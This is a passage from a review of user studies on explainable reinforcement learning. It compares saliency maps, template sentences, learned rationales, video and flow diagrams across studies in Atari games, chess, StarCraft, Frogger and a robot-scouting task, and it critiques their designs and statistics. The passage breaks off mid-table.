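Terra and colleagues use a language model to translate a person's question into a database query, but they produce the answer with a fixed template. They had tried using three language models, DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, to generate text from the logged data, but the models left out some information and presented some observations badly.

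The paper gives no error counts, and current models are far stronger than these three, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would make such errors today. Still, free wording carries a specific risk. If the text omits a condition, the fidelity scores for the rules no longer apply to it, and a reader can't tell that anything is missing.

### What the scores leave out about readers

The antenna agent's answer to "When will you uptilt?" starts with a condition on all five measurements, then "or" and another condition on all five, and continues from there. Terra and colleagues acknowledge that long explanations may exhaust people, but their experiments can't show at what length this happens, because a computer can apply 57 conditions as easily as two. The experiments also can't show whether the gain in F1 from extra levels is worth the effort of telling "low" from "between low and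 medium".

The scores also don't depend on how an explanation is presented. The rules would produce the same actions if the template said "the signal is poor" instead of a technical abbreviation and the word "low", and a heatmap would get the same score in red or in grey.

People also use knowledge that the rules lack, so someone who understands gravity might predict a LunarLander agent better than its explanation does, or might fill a gap in the explanation with a wrong guess. Huber and colleagues recommend computational tests as a first step because they take fewer resources than recruiting participants. They want both kinds of evidence, because user studies alone may measure only how convincing a heatmap looks. A heatmap with a perfect score on computational tests could still mislead a viewer into believing that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels.

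## User studies of heatmaps shown alone

Researchers have tested whether people learn anything from heatmaps by asking them to spot a flaw in an agent, predict its next move, solve puzzles with a map's help, or judge whether a map looks reasonable. The first three tasks come from papers from 2018 and 2019, and more recent studies mostly ask for viewers' judgements. The main studies of heatmaps shown alone cover saliency maps, not value heatmaps.

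### Spotting a planted flaw

Greydanus and colleagues wanted to know whether non-experts could recognize an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They trained two agents to copy a strong expert agent at Breakout, with "hint pixels" added to the top of each frame. One agent's hint pixels showed the expert's most likely action, while the control agent's were random. Both agents matched or beat the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

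Thirty-one students at Oregon State University watched videos of the two agents without saliency maps and answered multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same videos with the maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
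| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. The students also judged which visual information each agent mainly used. For the agent with useful hints, 67.7% chose the ball without the maps, and the same percentage chose the hint pixels with them. Students who changed their minds about robustness generally explained that this agent was attending to "the green dots".

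Every student saw the plain videos first, so the effect of the maps is hard to separate from the effect of repetition. By the second round, the students already knew the clips and the questions, and being asked again may have suggested that their first answers were wrong. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how many people change their answers without the maps. Repetition alone is unlikely to have led 21 people to the hint pixels, but it could account for part of the smaller shift on robustness.

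The flaw was also easy for a saliency map to show, because the hint pixels were in a fixed place, had no role in the game and strongly influenced the agent. A flaw such as poor timing has no single place on the screen to highlight. The students could also compare the flawed agent with a normal one, whereas an engineer often has only one agent and doesn't know whether it has a flaw. The survey is therefore good evidence that people can spot a conspicuous cue on a saliency map, but weak evidence that they would find an unknown fault.

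Later work on image classifiers gives a reason to doubt that they would. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) introduced datasets that made classifiers rely on misleading cues. It found that explanations can reveal a visible cue if the practitioner knows about it in advance, but none of the methods tested could conclusively detect an unknown one.

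Greydanus and colleagues describe a flaw that nobody had planted. On the saliency maps, several of their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts, so the researchers checked the game's rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. The maps were useful because they pointed to a possible problem that the researchers could then confirm without them. But the researchers had built the agents themselves, so the case doesn't show what a non-expert would have noticed.

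### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues gave 40 participants at the University of Pittsburgh two tasks with object saliency maps of Ms. Pac-Man. The first tested whether people could match the maps to gameplay. Participants watched a five-second clip twice, saw three saliency-map frames, and judged whether the frames came from that clip. In half of the 20 trials, the frames came from another clip, in which Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently.

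Participants were right 61.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so practice seems to have helped. The paper also reports a score of 0.81 for everyone's answers pooled together, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pooled answers separated matching from non-matching maps fairly well, even though a typical participant made many mistakes.

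In the second task, participants watched a clip that stopped just before an important move and predicted which way Pac-Man would go. After the clip, half saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw the same frames as saliency maps. Over ten trials, the saliency group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%.

The study is too small to establish Iyer and colleagues' conclusion that screenshots and maps were equally helpful. If the reported spreads of 12.8 and 10.4 points are standard deviations, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in favour of screenshots to 9 points in favour of maps. Participants could choose only directions that the walls allowed, so the score expected from guessing varied from trial to trial.

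#### The cherry and the pellets

Although the averages were similar, the screenshot group did better in the second trial, and the saliency group did better in the third and ninth. The overall variation between trials was statistically significant. The three individual differences are less certain, because none would pass the usual correction for ten comparisons.

In the ninth trial, Pac-Man was moving down toward a row of pellets and could either continue or turn left toward a cherry. Of the screenshot group, 75% predicted a left turn, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. They were reasoning as human players who know that fruit is worth having. Of the saliency group, 60% correctly predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down, and they pointed to the dark shapes below, which were the pellets.

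The saliency group did only slightly better than chance. Each group had 20 people, so its 60% is 12 people, and guessing between the two directions would have given about 10. The gap between the groups is wide mainly because the cherry misled the screenshot group. Still, the saliency group's explanations show that many of them used the map rather than simply guessing.

The map may also have revealed part of the answer, because the program calculates object scores for the agent's preferred action, which participants had to predict. A viewer who sees that the pellets below matter can guess the direction without learning anything that would help in another situation.

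The two groups also saw different information. The saliency group saw how much each object mattered, but the maps left out the walls and didn't make clear what the objects were. The screenshots showed both walls and objects, without the saliency scores. Nobody saw a saliency map laid over the game, so the study can't show whether the scores help people who can also see the ordinary screen. Iyer and colleagues suspect that the saliency group needed more training and that testing people in groups, with a projector, lowered their performance.

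### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people do a task of their own. They gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, which is the level of a strong club player. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with one of three maps that explained the move chosen by the chess engine Stockfish:

| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
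|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The study's three maps all highlight pieces on the same board and differ almost only in which pieces they mark, which is an unusual strength. The large gaps in accuracy therefore suggest that a heatmap's content can matter a great deal even when its form stays the same, and that a bad map is worse than none. Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the tactic.

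However, the paper describes its results inconsistently. Its text calls Iyer and colleagues' maps "marginally better" than no map, but the figures show that players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles and took 25 seconds longer. According to the introduction, SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither number matches a comparison in the table. The paper also reports no significance tests and doesn't give the number of answers behind each percentage. SARFA's lead over no map is promising, but its exact size is uncertain.

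Even a reliable gain would not show that players understood the engine. Stockfish's move in a puzzle is normally the solution, so a map that marks the pieces involved in that move is a hint. It can help players solve the puzzle without teaching them how Stockfish evaluates a position. Gyevnar and Towers cite the study as an example of measuring how well people and agents work together, rather than whether people can debug an agent. To test understanding, researchers could ask players to predict the engine's moves in positions where it makes a mistake. Stockfish also isn't a typical subject for this research, because the version in the study used a hand-designed evaluation and search instead of reinforcement learning.

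### Judging whether a map looks reasonable

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask, their network for drawing saliency maps, by showing 63 participants nine moves from Super Mario Bros, Enduro and Seaquest, each with its VisionMask map. They report that over 89% found the maps helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. According to the paper's appendix, participants answered yes or no based on whether the map's explanation matched their own understanding and was reasonable.

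Participants didn't rate any other method's maps, so the study can't show that VisionMask's are better. They also didn't have to predict or explain anything, so the study can't show that the maps improved their understanding, although the paper claims a significant improvement.

A more basic problem is that a map can match a viewer's expectations without showing what the agent relies on. Suppose a taxi agent has memorized that it should go south from a certain square, wherever the passenger is. An accurate saliency map would highlight the taxi's coordinates and not the passenger, but many viewers would call that map unreasonable and approve of a false one that highlighted the passenger.

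The earlier studies give examples of such expectations. Before seeing any maps, 21 of the 31 students believed that the Breakout agent with useful hints relied on the ball. A false map highlighting the ball would have looked reasonable to them. In the ninth Ms. Pac-Man trial, a map with a bright cherry would have matched what three quarters of the screenshot group wrongly believed about the agent. In both cases the actual map was useful because it contradicted what people expected.

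Human expectations are of some use in judging a heatmap. Beylier and colleagues describe research from 2021 in which agents' attention in Atari games gradually became more like the gaze of human players as the agents' play improved. A map that matches human expectations is therefore more plausible for a skilled agent than for a poor one, but this does little to help someone find out whether a particular agent is an exception.

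Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask's fidelity separately by keeping only the pixels that a map marked as important and checking whether the agent still chose the same action. It did in 95.9% of Mario frames with VisionMask's maps and in 16.9% with SARFA's. VisionMask has an advantage in this test because it is trained on almost exactly the same task, but the result depends on the agent's actions rather than on viewers' opinions.

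#### Measuring agreement with viewers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, scored saliency maps by how well they matched people's judgments of which objects matter. They recruited 30 people online and asked which objects in Pong, Space Invaders and BattleZone matter most to a player. Participants then watched videos with saliency maps and chose the objects they thought the agent was focusing on. For each question, the researchers listed the objects that more than half of the participants chose. The score is the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

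In Pong, for example, participants considered the player, the ball and the opponent important. When they watched the perturbation map, they thought the agent was focusing on these three and on the score display. The two lists share three of four objects, so the map scores 0.75. The participants' answers give the following scores for three of the methods:

| | Gradient map | Perturbation map | Concept-PPO |
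|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1 |
| BattleZone | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Concept-PPO, Ji and colleagues' own agent, has built-in maps that use a different colour for each type of object, and its training penalizes maps that differ from examples that people annotated. Its high agreement with viewers therefore results largely from its training. Participants also learned which objects it was supposed to focus on before they said where it was focusing, a hint they didn't get for the gradient and perturbation maps.

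A heatmap with a higher score is not necessarily a better explanation. Atrey and colleagues found that false scores on the game display changed how an Amidar agent played, even though a person would hardly look at the display to choose a move. If the Pong agent also uses the score display, the perturbation map correctly highlights it but loses a quarter of its marks for doing so.

The study gives better evidence on whether people can read the maps. Half of the participants thought the perturbation map for BattleZone highlighted "random and meaningless regions", compared with under 4% for Pong. Maps that people can read in a simple game may be of little use in one with more complex graphics.

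Ji and colleagues also asked people which type of map they preferred, and told them to favour maps that matched their own opinion and linked regions to predefined objects. Over 70% chose Concept-PPO in Pong and Space Invaders, and over 80% in BattleZone. But the gradient and perturbation maps could not meet the second criterion, because they don't label objects.

Ratings remain common in saliency-map research more generally. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps of image classifiers on a five-point scale, judging whether each map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. The study compares maps from three models without revealing which is which, so it can show which maps people prefer.

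Objective tests of newer maps are harder to find. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tests whether people can identify an agent's goal using SARFA and other kinds of explanation. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) introduces a saliency method for groups of agents but has no human evaluation yet. Its planned studies would measure how well the maps agree with human judgement and how useful they are for debugging.

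## User studies of text shown alone

Several studies compare different text explanations with each other and with no explanation. The texts have nearly the same form but give different information, which makes it easier to see whether content matters. In two of the larger studies, one kind of text helped people and another was no better than no explanation.

### What a scouting robot disclosed

Wang and colleagues tested their simulated scouting robot's template sentences on 220 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person carried out three missions with one version of the robot and decided at each of eight buildings whether to put on protective gear. Some people had a robot that was always right, while others had one that sometimes reported a dangerous building as safe because its faulty camera missed gunmen.

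Every version reported whether it considered the building safe. One version added nothing, and three added an explanation:

- the readings of two sensors, the chemical-weapons detector and the camera
- the readings of three sensors, including the microphone
- a confidence figure, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

With the robot that was always right, the explanations made no significant difference. With the faulty one, they made a large difference:

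| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |

The two-sensor sentences were no better than no explanation because they didn't help people decide. A teammate might learn that the camera was unreliable but still not know whether gunmen were inside. The microphone gave separate evidence about gunmen, and the confidence figure fell when the sensors disagreed.

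Two other differences could have affected the comparison of content. The two-sensor text also advised people whether to wear the gear, and the researchers cut this advice from the later versions as redundant. They also tested those versions in a second round.

#### Estimating over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following an agent's advice when the advice is wrong. The table doesn't show it directly, but it allows a rough estimate. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, put the robot's error rate at 16.7%. Let *r* be the share of right recommendations that people followed and *w* the share of wrong ones. Refusing a wrong recommendation is a correct decision, so:

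$$\text{followed} = 0.833\,r + 0.167\,w \qquad \text{correct} = 0.833\,r + 0.167\,(1-w)$$

Solving these equations for each group gives:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

On this estimate, the two useful explanations roughly halved over-reliance and made people more willing to accept good advice. These changes are not visible in the total share of recommendations followed, which rose only slightly and not significantly.

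With confidence figures, trust ratings also no longer separated the faulty robot, which was wrong one time in six, from the one that was always right. People rated the faulty robot's ability at 6.15 on average and the perfect robot's at 6.18. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more with an explanation because it was more useful to them.

Self-reported understanding is even less reliable here. The confidence group felt they understood the robot's decision-making, although people cannot learn from a percentage how the robot reached it. Wang and colleagues call this concerning. They did not test whether people who got the sensor readings could tell that the camera was the faulty part.

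The researchers excluded 18 people for incomplete answers, all from groups that got explanations. If these were impatient readers, excluding them may have made the explanations look better than they are. The two papers also report the same averages for several groups, so they probably share data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Causes and effects in a strategy game

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested how well people understood an agent by having them predict its next action. The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game of building bases and armies.

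A designer first draws a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others, and labels each arrow with an action. While the agent trains, a program estimates how much each action changes each variable. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports the first and last steps. For example, its explanation for why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks is that the agent needs more supply depots and that its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

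The study had 120 participants from Mechanical Turk in four equal groups. They watched five 15-second clips, and those who got explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions about the agent's actions. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips. They earned 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
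|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 |

People given the shorter causal explanations scored higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the relevant-variable sentences (p = 0.034). The gain was modest. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right and people without any got about 4.2. Adding detail brought no further gain.

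The relevant-variable sentences, based on one of Khan and colleagues' templates, had the form "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P". Their effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of no explanation (p = 0.93). This is likely because they state an effect of the action but not what that effect is for, so they help little in a new situation.

Both kinds of text came with a small graph, so the difference between them mostly reflects their content, but the difference between either one and no explanation also includes the effect of the graph. A group with no explanation is also easy to outperform because it has less material to study. *CausalXRL* (2026) uses a tougher control in a strategy game, letting the control group look back at earlier states while the other group gets local causal models instead.

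Participants in Madumal and colleagues' study also rated the explanations. They rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable ones, on a five-point scale, for completeness, satisfaction and level of detail. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly, even though their predictions did. Trust did not differ significantly either.

These explanations relied on an unusually accurate model. It predicted the StarCraft agent's actions up to 94.7% of the time, but a taxi agent's at most 74.2%. Readers of causal explanations of the taxi agent might learn less, or something false. The designer also has to draw the causal arrows correctly, since the program learns only the strength of each effect.

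### User results for the early templates

The relevant-variable group's sentences left out the counts and any proof that the action was best, so the group only partly tests Khan and colleagues' minimal sufficient explanations. Khan and colleagues surveyed students about the complete method, and most found human advisers' explanations easier to understand than the method's, but the survey measured only students' opinions.

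*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes another study with Khan-style sentences. Its 30 participants saw StarCraft II agents with these sentences, causal explanations or no explanations, and then predicted actions in new clips. The predictions were only meant to get people thinking before they wrote their own explanations, so the study wasn't designed to find out which text worked best.

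As described earlier, the checks of Elizalde and colleagues' power-plant templates compared the program with an expert. They did not test whether the text makes trainees better at running the plant, which would require comparing trainees with and without it.

### "Must" and "may" in a team of agents

A team of agents is harder to explain than a single agent, because each may have its own policy and see only the squares around it. Without a shared clock, the record may not show whether one agent finished its task before another started a different one. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses templates that express this uncertainty. A sentence might state that task A *must* be complete before two agents can do task C, and that task B *may* need to be complete too.

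In a study, 21 people each answered questions about a search-and-rescue team with four agents and four tasks, using these sentences for some questions and a baseline for the others. The baseline applied Hayes and Shah's method to each agent separately and merged the results. With each method, participants answered two questions about when agents do a task, two about why agents don't do it, and two about what agents do next.

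People answered significantly more questions of all three types correctly with the new sentences. The average gain was two to three times the standard deviation of individual gains, which is very large. They also rated the new sentences higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust, and took no longer to answer.

Changing "must" to "may" adds information, because the reader learns that the order is uncertain. Changing "may need to be" to "might need to be" would change only the wording. The result is therefore evidence that the content made a difference.

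The size of the gain depends on a weak baseline. Boggess and colleagues explain that the baseline can omit conditions that involve several agents, or include irrelevant ones that a single agent happened to observe. The study shows that explanations built for one agent don't work well when merged for a team, but it gives less evidence about how the new sentences would do in a larger setting. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the method found 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, so every condition would be worded with "may" and a reader would learn little.

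A second study, with 20 people, compared two summaries of the team's behaviour. One was a table of each robot's tasks with a list of rules about their order, and the other was a set of graphs, one per robot. On average, people answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the table and rules and 3.1 with the graphs. The summaries differed in content as well as form, since people had to work out from the graphs how the robots cooperated.

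Participants learned their scores before rating the summaries, but they rated the table and rules significantly higher only for completeness. Boggess and colleagues suspect that people liked the graphs because they resemble familiar flowcharts.

### Rationales learned from players

The cleanest way to test wording would be to give everyone the same facts in different words. Wang and colleagues cite such a test from medicine, in which people made better decisions when they read a risk as a percentage (67%) than as a frequency (2 out of 3). But people in the same study preferred words to numbers, so the wording people prefer doesn't necessarily lead to the best decisions.

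Rationales are worded much more naturally. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, a game in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and a river of floating logs. It built a grammar from 225 pairs of moves and reasons, then trained a network to turn a move and the game states before and after it into a sentence.

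The network's sentences matched the correct grammar rule in 69% to 80% of test cases, depending on the map. A baseline that always used the most common rule matched in 17% to 20%. This is good evidence that the sentences suited the situation, but not evidence about the agent's reasons, because the grammar describes what players would say.

In the user study, three robots acted identically. One gave rationales, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a retrospective on the project, reports that 53 people watched them. Participants found the rationales more satisfying, but the study can't show whether they liked the natural wording or getting a reason.

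In a later, larger project, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected over 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players, pausing the game for ten seconds after each move. They trained two versions of the text generator. The *focused-view* version receives a seven-by-seven area around the frog and tends to produce short sentences about the next step. The *complete-view* version receives the whole board and produces longer sentences that mention later steps.

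In the first of two studies, 128 people rated rationales for five moves on how convincing, human-like, adequate and understandable they were. The generated rationales scored well above randomly chosen human ones and below the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the random baseline is easy to beat, because a random rationale may mention cars or logs that aren't there.

In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions directly:

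| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

The moves in both studies came from human players, not a trained agent, so the ratings show how well a text fits a person's move but not whether the text would help anyone understand an agent's policy.

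### Trust without a reason

The comparison of the two versions shows that text alone can raise trust. The frog made the same moves in both, but about three quarters of participants had more confidence in it when they read the longer rationales. One explained that this agent "thinks about future steps", but the foresight was only in the text and came from how much of the board the text generator could see.

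Rationales don't draw on the policy, so two agents that make the same move in the same state get the same kind of rationale. If one taxi responds to the passenger's location and another follows a memorized route, a reader would expect both to turn east for a passenger in the east, but would be wrong about the second. Milani and colleagues warn about this unfounded trust.

Ehsan and colleagues compare rationales to the reasons people give for their own behaviour. They argue that people often lack full access to their reasons and make up plausible ones when asked, yet others accept these as some insight into their minds. The researchers don't claim that rationales reveal how an agent decides, and where accuracy matters, they recommend adding other kinds of explanation. An agent can produce rationales quickly enough for live teamwork, and people without technical training can understand them.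 Rationales may also make people more satisfied with a system and more willing to use it.

This argument is reasonable for a game character or a companion robot, but its weakest part is the comparison with people. People can understand each other's accounts partly because they have similar goals and habits of thought, whereas Ehsan and colleagues chose Frogger partly because reinforcement-learning agents don't learn to play it the way people do.

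The participants also wanted to use rationales for tasks that need accuracy. One preferred the complete view because it would help them find and fix the faulty step in a robot's reasoning. But a step described in a rationale might never have been part of that reasoning.

### Sentences that claim more than the program checked

Text based on a real calculation can also mislead if the wording is too strong. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, surveyed 12 people about explanations from a program that schedules nurses. The program uses hand-written rules, not reinforcement learning, and its "policies" are rules such as a nurse's preferred shift. To explain why a nurse didn't get a certain shift, it creates a new schedule that includes that assignment and reports which rules the new schedule breaks.

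Twelve participants read two explanations. For each, nine said it made sense on first reading, and at least ten rated their understanding at 4 or 5 out of 5. Three wanted more information from the first explanation and five from the second. The survey included no other text for comparison and didn't test understanding, so it shows only that most readers found the sentences clear.

The second explanation stated that "all possible schedules" would violate a rule if the nurse got the shift. But the program had stopped searching at a five-second limit and used the latest schedule it had found, so it had not ruled out a schedule that breaks no rules. A note added that other schedules might violate different policies, but didn't mention that one might violate none. None of the 12 said that the explanation failed to make sence, and they had no way to spot the overstatement. Replacing "all possible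 schedules" with "the best schedule found in the time available" would correct it.

### Text written by language models

Boggess and colleagues suggest using large language models to make their explanations clearer. The models could make stiff template sentences read more naturally, but they could also change the content. In Terra and colleagues' trial, language models left out some of the logged information. Small changes in wording can matter as much as omissions. If a model rewrote "task A must be completed, and task B may need to be" as "once tasks A and B are complete", the sentence would be shorter and easier to read, but it would present an uncertain condition as certain.

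The risk of invented reasons depends on what the language model receives. Like Ehsan and colleagues' generators, a model that gets only the state and the action has to supply a reason based on what people usually write. If it also gets conditions computed from the policy, someone can check its text against those conditions.

Researchers could separate the effects of wording and information by giving one group template sentences, a second group the same facts in a language model's words, and a third group equally fluent text with one invented condition. The scouting-robot task would suit this test because the robot sometimes gives bad advice, and researchers could count how often each group follows it. Ratings alone would be a poor substitute, because many of Ehsan and colleagues' participants preferred the more detailed rationales even when the grammar was faulty, and they could not check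 whether the details were true.

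## Studies that compare text, pictures and video directly

Studies that compare text with pictures or video give conflicting results. In one, every participant preferred diagrams to text. In another, people predicted an agent's behavior best after reading sentences, and in a third, video did far better than both text and a saliency map. Most of these studies changed the content of the explanations along with their form, so either could account for the result.

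### Identifying an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* puts into practice the goal-identification test that Gyevnar and Towers had described. Towers, Du and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- *Eat dots*: +1 for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: +1 for each pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten while a pill makes it edible.
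- *Survive*: +0.5 for every time step alive.
- *Lose a life*: −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

One hundred people recruited online answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation. The first was a video of the agent playing from a similar situation in its training. The second used text and a chart to show the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps. The third was a sentence naming the agent's next action, and the fourth was a SARFA map for that action. A random guess had a 25% chance of being correct.

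| | Correct answers | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next-action sentence | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with five to nine people with each of the other explanations. About five would be expected to do so by guessing.

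The result for expected rewards depends heavily on one goal. People recognized the agent's goal 50.5% of the time when it was trying to lose a life, since only that agent had negative expected rewards, but they averaged about 30% on the other three goals. In principle, the chart distinguishes those goals too. It should show a steady 0.5 at every step for an agent rewarded for surviving, and separate rewards of 1 for an agent rewarded for eating dots. But people need to know something about rewards to see the difference, and they rated this explanation the hardest to use.

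The next-action sentence also did well on the survival goal, with 46.5%. Much of that probably came from guessing, because people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers about these sentences, which alone would give 36%. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

Even with the video, people confused agents whose goals led to similar play. They were right 69.3% of the time about the agent that ate pills and ghosts, but they mistook the dot-eating agent for that one about as often as they identified it correctly.

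#### Systematic errors with the saliency map

For all four goals, the most common answer with the SARFA map was wrong. People most often thought that the dot-eating agent and the agent trying to survive were pursuing pills and ghosts, that the agent pursuing pills and ghosts was trying to survive, and that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots.

Towers and colleagues explain that people can identify an agent's goal from a saliency map only if the network uses the features they consider important for that goal. If the map highlights a ghost, for example, the agent could be trying to eat it, avoid it or run into it.

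The evidence for a consistent pattern is weaker than it first appears. If everyone had guessed, there would still have been about a three in ten chance that the right answer was not the most common choice for any of the four goals. The clearest error was over the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people took for a dot-eater in 37 of 100 answers. Overall accuracy was 22.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so people may have learned nothing about the goal from the maps.

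#### Confidence and ratings

People were overconfident with every explanation, but most of all with the next-action sentence and the map. They marked about half of those answers "confident" or "very confident", but these answers were right about as often as guesses.

With the video, accuracy generally rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the next-action sentence, Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but that trend comes from the two extreme ratings, which people rarely chose. Accuracy was about 29% at each of the three middle levels, which account for 343 of the 400 answers.

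People's ratings of each explanation afterwards did not correlate with their accuracy. A designer who relied on these ratings would correctly choose the video but would rank the next-action sentence second and the expected rewards last. People felt the sentence helped them understand the agent's goal almost as well as the video did, although their accuracy with the sentence was 24 percentage points lower.

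Towers and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and with only four questions per explanation, a single mistake could noticeably change a person's score. The survey checked comprehension at the start but not whether people kept paying attention. The agents also sometimes pursued their own goals poorly, which could make even an accurate explanation misleading.

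#### Form or time span

The explanations in this comparison differed in content as well as presentation. The video and the expected rewards cover many future steps, while the sentence and the map cover only the next action. Accuracy varied more with the number of steps covered than with whether the explanation used text or pictures. This makes sense because a single move to the left in this task could serve any of the four goals.

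To test the effect of video itself, researchers could give another group a written description of the same clip, such as "Pac-Man eats a pill, turns round and chases two ghosts". They would also need a group that watches the agent play without an explanation. Otherwise, they can't tell how much of what people learn comes from the clip's similarity to the current situation and how much they would learn from any clip of the agent.

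### Flow diagrams and long sentences

Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer's flow diagrams with text from Hayes and Shah's method. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both on the taxi game.

With each interface, the students read the answers to three "why", three "why not" and three "when" questions. They told the researcher when they thought they understood an answer. The average times were:

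| | Why? | Why not? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagrams | 39.7 seconds | 58.5 seconds | 56.2 seconds |
| Text | 97.8 seconds | 86.9 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

The times for text cover only the trials that students completed. They gave up on several others because the sentences were too long and hard to follow, so the average times probably understate how difficult the text was.

On seven-point scales for how easy the explanations were to understand and to process mentally, every student gave the diagrams a 6 or 7 and the text a 5 or less. The diagrams also scored significantly higher for increasing trust. All ten students preferred the diagrams, and four said they were more succinct.

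None of these measures shows whether the students understood the taxi correctly. The students also explored a robot that could carry two boxes but, unexpectedly, always delivered one before picking up the next. They said the diagrams helped them understand why. The researchers could have tested this by asking them to predict the robot's moves in new situations.

The explanations also differed in content, because PolicyExplainer's answers to "when" questions give at most three sets of conditions, whereas the text gives them all. Students could also use the rest of PolicyExplainer's interface, which includes Q-values, the agent's current subgoal and an animation of its route. All ten students found the views of the state and the route particularly helpful. The study therefore compared the text with a whole set of visual tools. A fairer test would present the same three sets of conditions in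 short sentences.

Mishra and colleagues also showed both interfaces to three HIV researchers, with an agent that recommends drug treatments as the example. All three found PolicyExplainer easier to use, but one asked for more written annotations to help people without a computing background, which suggests that the diagrams were not always clear without words.

### Influence sentences and a value heatmap

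Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested explanations based on their influence predictors, one for each source of reward. In the journal version of their work (2025), 81 people watched an agent cross a grid to a green square. Some coloured shapes on the grid carried a penalty, but participants weren't told which.

Participants predicted three times whether the agent would go up or down. The researchers rigged the first round by making whichever shape would prove the participant wrong dangerous. They kept the same shape dangerous in the next two rounds, so people could learn from their mistake. After each prediction, everyone saw the correct answer, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation:

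- *Influence sentences* named the danger, for example by warning that going down would take the agent near "the dangerous blue obstacles".
- A *value heatmap* covered the whole grid.
- *Q-value sentences* gave the average for each route, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down.

| | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence sentences | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
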